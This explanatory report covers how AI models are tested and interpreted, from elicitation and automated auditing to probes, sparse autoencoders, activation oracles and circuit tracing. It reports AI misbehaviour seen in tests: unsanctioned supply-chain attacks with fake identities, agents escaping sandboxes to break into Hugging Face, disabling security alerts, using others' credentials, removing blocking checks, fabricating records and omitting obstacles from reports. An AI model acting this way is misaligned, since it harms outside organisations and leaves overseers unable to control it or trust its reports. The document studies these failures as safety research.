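Some tests are meant to measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model can break into a company's network, in case a criminal asks it to. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, inadequate tools or too little time. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers can never be sure they have found the best way to elicit an ability, so the best result so far is only a lower bound on it.

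AISI's Zero Energy test shows how much the conditions matter. It simulates the protected network of a fictional research company and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the model would have scored zero with a five-hour limit.

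A one-day cut-off would also have made OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra look much weaker than it was. That model solved the network in every run it completed, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours. AISI has found more generally that raising the compute limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

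The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every Zero Energy run. AISI noted that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve results, so these failures do not show that a skilled person using GPT-5.6 Sol would also fail.

The successes also need careful interpretation, because a misconfigured router gave the agents an easier start than AISI intended, no security staff were watching the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The results are a lower bound on what the models can do in that simulation, but not necessarily on what they can do to a bank. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but also warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

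Elicitation matters most when a company cites a low score as a reason to release a model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued in 2025 that the leading companies elicited too little, and so underestimated their models' capabilities, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge the size of the error. A company has less reason to push a model to its limit when a high score would force it to delay a release, so outside testers with enough time and access are valuable.

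### Automated auditors and real work

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described how the company combines several sources of evidence about whether its models behave as intended. When OpenAI discovers a failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks based on that failure and runs them on each new model. These tasks show whether a known problem has returned, but they are less useful for finding unknown ones. A model may also pass them because similar tasks appeared in its training.

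To look for unknown problems, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power and asks them to find ways a model might misbehave. An auditor agent sets up a task, watches what the model does and changes the task for the next attempt. For example, if the model completes a data-repair job honestly, the agent might delete some of the records and see whether the model admits that they are missing. The auditors found models that made up replacement records without telling the user. Other models used someone else's credentials or removed checks that blocked their progress.

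Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, points out that pre-deployment assessments justify more confidence only if they reliably detect misalignment when it is present. Suppose that before an audit there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain fault, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor catches 90 percent of faulty models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If it catches 30 percent, the chance falls only to about 15 percent. Nobody knows the detection rate for faults that no auditor has yet found, although researchers can estimate it for faults they plant.

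OpenAI also watches what its models do for its own staff. The tasks are real, so testers do not have to guess what people will ask. In one case that few testers would have thought to test, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

This method's weakness is that OpenAI's researchers are unusual users, so a model may behave well for them and badly for a hospital or a teenager. Rare failures can also take a long time to appear, the monitoring software may miss them, and safeguards that block an action hide what would have followed. To compare models on equal terms, OpenAI removes identifying details from stored conversations and has each model continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. Mistakes in the simulation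 can let the model being tested detect that the situation is artificial, which may change how it acts.

### Forecasting rare outputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome the limit set by the rule of three. They measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can multiply the probabilities of the pieces in a particular harmful answer to find its chance of appearing, without waiting for it to appear. For broader kinds of behaviour, they can run the same query many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.

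The researchers then looked at the most dangerous queries in the sample. They found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries n grows, roughly as

−ln p_max ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the test results. For illustration, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent −8 has shrunk to −4 while the number of queries rose a hundredfold. If the pattern holds for another hundredfold, the worst of a million queries will produce the harmful answer once in every 100 attempts. An ordinary test that ran each of the 10,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing.

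Jones and colleagues could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This improves on counting failures because it also uses near misses, which a simple pass doesn't record. The method still assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. It would also probably miss a behaviour that appears only after a secret password, since ordinary queries would show no rise in its probability.

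### The Astra tests of 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would stay within the limits of a simulated security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that others will install. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 completed none.

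The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI ran a smaller set of tests on that model. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, AISI would have needed about 47 clean runs to rule out a rate as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Completed attacks also depend on skill, so a less capable model may score lower because its attempts fail. However, AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from GPT-6 Astra.

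Unclear instructions might have explained the attacks, so AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. It said the main limitation of the results was that the model may have been aware it was in a simulation.

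OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be correct, because a model can improve on average and still become worse in one uncommon situation. The coding tasks resemble everyday work at OpenAI, while AISI built its exercise using information from earlier incidents. The average is the better guide for a company that wants help with routine programming, but it could badly mislead someone planning to give the model a security job with internet access.

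Tests had a more direct effect on the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what work it had done. Her statement includes no failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell where the bar was or how far below it the model fell.

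OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 was better or worse than GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models become more capable. The GPT-6.2 results give this view some support, since OpenAI saw more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

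### When the test does the damage

A test of dangerous abilities has to give a model the chance to use them. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. The agents came from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, and the intrusion involved four accounts on four outside services. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that the agents used an internal software repository as a message board to share the exploits that led to the attack.

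Anthropic had accidents too. SC Media reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. In one, a model published a malicious software package that real machines downloaded and ran. The rate is tiny, but two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

AISI found a much higher rate in its own accident, where agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other involved an OpenAI model. The test was meant to stay within simulated networks, but according to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker.

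Testers can reduce this danger by disconnecting models from the internet, and Anthropic has temporarily stopped many of the tests that gave models internet access. It has added real-time monitoring to those that still need the web. But testing an agent offline is less realistic, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave once customers connect it.

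## Reading a model's internal state

A large language model computes hundreds of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one) it processes. Anyone with white-box access can record them. Researchers have several ways of turning activations into something readable, such as a warning that a request is harmful or a sentence describing what the activations contain. These methods can reveal things that a behavioural test misses because they never appear in the model's answer.

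All of these methods can provide evidence that information is present in the activations, meaning that a person or a program can work it out from the numbers, but not that the model uses it. For example, a tiny network might have one neuron whose activation equals a patient's age plus blood pressure, another whose activation equals the age alone, and a final unit that subtracts the second from the first. A researcher can read the age perfectly from the second neuron, but the age cancels out in the subtraction, so the output depends only on blood pressure. To learn whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

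For some purposes, it is enough to detect that a concept is represented in the model's activations. A company that wants to block requests for help with nerve agents needs to recognise those requests, whatever the model would have done with the information. A claim that a model planned to deceive its user needs more evidence, since the activations may represent deception only because the conversation is about a spy novel.

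### Probes

A probe is the simplest of these tools. It takes the activations h₁ to h_d at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The result p is an estimate of the probability that the property is present. For example, if there are only two activations, 1.2 and 1.6, their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the constant is −1, then the sum is 0.72 + 1.28 − 1 = 1. This makes p about 0.73. The weights define a direction, and if we draw the activations as an arrow, the probe measures how far the arrow extends in that direction.

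To train a probe for harmful requests, developers collect examples that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless. They run the language model on each example and save the activations from a chosen layer. They then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probe's output p is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the others. This is ordinary machine learning trained on activations, so it has the usual weaknesses. If the harmful examples are all bluntly worded, the probe may learn to detect bluntness. Developers also need to have thought of the property and be able to label examples of it. Labelling is difficult for deception because they need examples in which they know the model is deceiving someone.

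Probes add very little computation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights and performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. Its activations at one layer are 8,192 numbers, which the model has to compute anyway, so a probe adds only 8,192 multiplications, or less than one part in eight million. A company can therefore run a probe, or even dozens, on every request.

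In a fireside chat, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research gave Neel Nanda five seconds to guess whether the simplest kind of probe would be good enough to help keep a dangerous model under control. Nanda answered "60% yes".

### Why most alarms can be false

A probe that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 90. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which adds 9,999 false alarms:

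share of alarms that are correct = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A held-out test can easily hide how many of a probe's alarms will be false in use. A probe that detects 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will raise 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones in a test with 1,000 requests of each kind, so about 99 percent of its alarms will be correct. That share will be lower in use, where harmful requests are far rarer, even if the probe's error rates stay the same.

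How much this matters depends on what the company does with an alarm. If it suspends accounts automatically, about 99 in every 100 suspensions will be for harmless requests. If it sends flagged requests to a slower and more expensive check, the probe is very useful, because the second check has to handle only about 1 percent of the traffic. Suppose the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. Then both checks will flag 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so 45 percent of the final alarms will be correct. However, 19 harmful requests will get through, instead of the 10 that the probe alone would miss.

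Developers can also raise the probe's alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. For half of its alarms to be correct without a second check, the probe would have to flag only about 0.009 percent of harmless requests while still catching 90 percent of harmful ones.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that neural network researchers risk similar false findings, because many of their methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

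One of the paper's experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether a film review was positive or negative, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. They then trained probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. They could not statistically distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer, although the trained model's advantage seemed to grow in the later layers.

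A probe can work well on a network with random weights because the information is already in the text. The words "awful" and "wonderful" enter the network as different lists of numbers, and the random weights scramble those lists without making them identical. With enough labelled reviews, a probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with positive reviews and which go with negative ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using random copies as a routine check. If researchers make B copies, and the method does at least as well on k of them as on the trained model, the estimated probability of such a good result from a random network is

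p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If there are 20 copies and none matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the check need not take much compute.

Some findings hold up under this check. In another experiment, probes on a small open model called Pythia-160m estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The lists of numbers that represent the names as they enter the model accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added to the geographical information in those lists, which are themselves a product of training, but by much less than a comparison with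 guessing would suggest.

A company can still use a probe that catches harmful requests, since it only needs the alarms to be correct, but these findings mean that a simple classifier that reads the request itself might work as well. The random copies matter more when someone claims that the model has worked something out for itself, such as that a user's story is false, because the probe may just be picking up the user's choice of words.

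### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to discover a model's features without labels, and in particular to separate the concepts that share neurons under superposition. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic has two parts. The encoder takes the model's activations at one layer, written as a list x, and computes a strength for each feature i:

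fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as a probe does. Any negative result becomes zero, which switches the feature off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the active features, each of which has its own direction dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small on average:

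loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

As an example of the penalty's effect, suppose the dictionary has three directions of length 1, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Two units of the third direction reconstruct it exactly, as do 1.2 units of the first plus 1.6 units of the second. The penalty is 2λ for the single feature and 2.8λ for the mixture, so training favours the single feature. The encoder has to learn to keep the other two features at zero for this activation. For the first direction, it could use the weights (1, −0.75), which give 1 for the activation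 (1, 0) but 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 for (1.2, 1.6).

This preference assumes that few concepts are present at once. If the first two concepts were present together, at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, the autoencoder would replace them with the third concept, which was not there. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strong a feature is. In the example, the loss with the third direction at strength a is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 1.9 instead of 2.

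When Templeton and colleagues began, researchers had shown that the method worked on small models but did not know whether it would work on a commercial one. They applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many features were easy to recognise. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

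The larger dictionaries also had a higher share of dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as features that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features, roughly 12 million. The reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent that no feature accounted for. A search through the dictionary will not find anything dangerous that lies in that remainder.

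Some features responded to text about deception, power-seeking or biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. A model would need a feature for deception to help someone write a detective story, for example.

### Naming features and checking the names

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains how researchers automate the work. They collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To check the description, they can give only that description to another language model and have it predict how strongly the feature will activate on each word of new text. The description scores higher the more closely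 these predictions match the real activations.

In the 2023 OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on such a check. Even a high score is ambiguous, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, a language model was given it along with passages in which some tokens were marked, and had to judge whether the marked tokens really activated the feature.

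For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random numbers in place of each token, even when a word repeated. The scores fell almost to chance, so the method needs some regularity in the input but not a trained model. For the smallest models, though, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and other researchers had found a clear difference for one-layer models.

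The features differed, however. Those from random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful of tokens, and were no more complex in later layers than in earlier ones. In trained models, later features responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. A feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe, so it scores well, and even a random network can have one. The score measures whether a feature's trigger can be described, so a high score is poor evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

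In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried using them to build probes that work better on unfamiliar data, but ordinary probes did better. One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use everything in the activation and is trained on labels for the exact property it needs to detect. An autoencoder loses whatever it cannot reconstruct, and it may not have a feature for that property.

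In his conversation with Clymer, Nanda called the hope of perfectly deciphering a model's true set of concepts "so hopeless", but he did not want the field to abandon the tool. He still recommended it to researchers who are confused about a model and need ideas about what to investigate. It has an advantage over probes here, because a probe can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of. Work on the method has also continued elsewhere, including early work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) on a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

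### Asking questions about activations

Both probes and autoencoders leave people to interpret numbers. A newer approach trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and put a few placeholder symbols in front of it, one for each activation they want to ask about. After the copy's second layer, they add the studied model's activation v to the copy's own activation h at that placeholder:

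h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect. The copy then generates an answer, and training adjusts the copy to bring its answer closer to the correct one.

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the studied model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the question was about those instructions. For others, they turned existing collections of labelled text into yes-or-no questions. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These examples require no labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion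 weights, and the equivalent of 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

An oracle might succeed by working out what the text said and answering from that, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To rule it out, researchers have to ask about something the text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained models on their biographies. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person's tastes. The oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for copies without the special training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time.

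In these results, oracles recovered some information that was not in the text but missed most of it. The open models answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so asking the model works better than using an oracle unless the model might hide the answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

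The other 79 percent of the answers look like the correct ones, because oracles aren't trained to express doubt. The question can also suggest a plausible answer. If someone asks whether a model believes its user is Russian, an oracle can answer yes without finding anything in the activations.

### Translating activations into words and back

Natural-language autoencoders avoid that problem by not asking a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the studied model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the words alone, then the words must carry much of the information in it. The training has four steps:

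1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each one.
2. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the studied model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.
3. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions of further activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description.
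4. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, favours the descriptions that led to a small error. The reconstructor also adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times. The error for an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ is |h − ĥ|², and the researchers convert it into a score:

score = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

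A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The systems scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after the second step and between 0.6 and 0.8 by the end. The first two steps are necessary because the reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are readable English. In some early experiments without those steps, the reconstructions improved while the descriptions turned into garbled text.

The method helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that led to a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone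 had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions had prompted the search, but the researchers could read the examples directly, so the examples help confirm that the descriptions were right about the main point.

Other descriptions are harder to interpret. In one test, the model worked out a sum as 491, but the researchers had rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone, though a different reader might have concluded that it lied.

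### Invented descriptions

Natural-language autoencoders often produce fabricated claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of the Claude Opus 4.6 version's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 percent of those about particular people or things and 24 percent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, since these are more often true.

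The researchers could check these claims against the text. Nobody can do that for claims about unspoken thoughts, which are the main reason to use the method. A reader has to assume that the verbaliser is about as reliable on thoughts as on texts, or look for separate evidence, as the researchers did with the Russian replies.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that the reconstruction score does not guarantee any accuracy in the descriptions. The paper compared two versions of the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one prepared normally and the other with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, the normal version scored 0.70 and the false one 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the false version's claims were still implausible. Only 7.6 percent of the normal version's claims were plausible, down from 21 percent before reinforcement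 learning.

A few true fragments probably account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Even when Claude made things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work found that the paragraph about the last token matters most for the reconstruction. A version trained only on those final paragraphs scored 0.67. False claims may also carry information in a code that only the reconstructor can use, for instance if the verbaliser always mentions Portuguese fishermen when the text is about weaving.

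More encouragingly, when Claude ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 12 percent of training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Errors that vary with the text are much harder to remove. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and the Opus 4.6 version makes far more plausible claims. But its reconstruction score is lower, at 0.61, so users cannot tell which system is more truthful by comparing scores.

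The amount of computation required also limits the method. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Developers can use the method to investigate a suspicious conversation, but they still need something like a probe to monitor all the others.

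### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to separate what a model is ready to put into words from everything else in its activations. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of the rates at which each output changes as each input changes. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the effect of each activation on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts.

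Suppose that pushing the model's activations slightly in one direction makes it more likely to say "France" across thousands of unrelated texts. The lens would then associate that direction with France, even in a text where the model never says the word. The J-space is the set of all such directions.

A probe for France could succeed by detecting any trace of the word left in the activations. The Jacobian lens picks out patterns by their effect on the model's later output. Anthropic reports that once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more demanding abilities. These results are evidence that the model uses the information as well as containing it, and probes and dictionaries of features cannot provide such evidence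 alone.

The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays unconscious. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They exchanged drafts and questions with one of the paper's authors while writing their commentary, so it is an informed opinion but not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and adds that the result does not settle whether Claude has experiences, though monitoring a model does not require an answer to that question.

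How much the model can do without the J-space matters more for monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without it. If a harmful habit works in the same automatic way, a monitor that reads only the J-space will miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar worry about their own method, because a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it in the activations.

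## Tracing how a model computes an answer

A causal explanation of a model's behaviour is a claim that changing one internal part would change the output in a stated way. An example is the claim that replacing the pattern for France at layer 20 with the pattern for Italy would change the model's answer from Paris to Rome. A researcher with white-box access can test this by making the replacement and checking the answer. The claim that the activations at layer 20 contain the concept of France is not a causal explanation, because the model might not use that concept to produce its answer.

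### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation disables a part of the network. Researchers set that part's activation to zero, or fix it at its average over many inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. If the output stays the same, either the model did not need that part for this input or other parts of the model compensated.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h at a strength α:

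h′ = h + αv

A researcher who has found a direction associated with refusal can add it to the model's activations and see whether the model starts refusing harmless requests, or subtract it and see whether the model stops refusing harmful ones. Steering also has practical uses, such as trying to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, the two runs might use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". A language model gives every candidate word a raw score before it picks one, and a researcher can subtract the score for Rome from the score for Paris. The difference might be 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run), which makes Paris about 55 times as likely as Rome, and −2 on the Colosseum prompt (the altered run), which makes Rome about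 seven times as likely as Paris.

The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again. This time, at one layer and on the last word of the landmark's name, she overwrites the activations with those she saved from the clean run. The measure rises to 2.5, so the model now prefers Paris by about 12 to 1, although the prompt still mentions the Colosseum. The patched part has restored this share of the difference:

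(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

She can repeat this at every layer and word to map where the information about the landmark travels. The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both ask for a city, so the parts that make the model name a city rather than an architect behave the same way in both runs, and patching them has no effect. To find those parts, she would need a different pair of prompts, such as one asking for the Eiffel Tower's city and another asking for its designer.

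The percentages restored by different parts of the network can also add up to more than 100, because two parts may each carry enough information to produce "Paris", and each may restore 75 percent by itself. She can check for this by patching in the opposite direction. If she copies the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and the measure falls only from 4 to 3.4, she has removed 10 percent of the difference, so other parts must be able to supply the answer.

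### Attribution graphs

Patching works best when researchers already have an idea of what to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method meant to suggest the idea. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one word of output. The steps, as they applied them at Anthropic, are these:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons. It has features, like a sparse autoencoder, but the features predict what the layers of neurons will output from what goes into them, so they stand in for the computation itself. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. The largest replacement for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
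2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. Error terms make up the difference between its outputs and those of the real neurons. The researchers also hold attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, exactly as it was in the original run. The adjusted replacement then gives the same output as the model.
3. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from node s to node t has the size a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight connecting them.
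4. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings.
6. Change the features in the original model, and check whether the output and the other features respond as the graph predicts.

The edges are easy to interpret because those leading into a feature sum to its total input. If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Texas, it contributes 1.5. If the Texas feature's total input is 2, the Dallas feature accounts for three quarters of it.

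Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent, but the remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The simple diagrams Anthropic publishes are summaries that a person has made from these pruned graphs.

The sixth step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the model. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the model on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the model gave one next word a very high probability, so the test was harder than ordinary text.

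### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one word at a time, so the researchers expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

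The graph suggested that the model planned how the second line would end before writing any of it, then chose words that led to that ending. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and, through features for comparisons, to the word "like".

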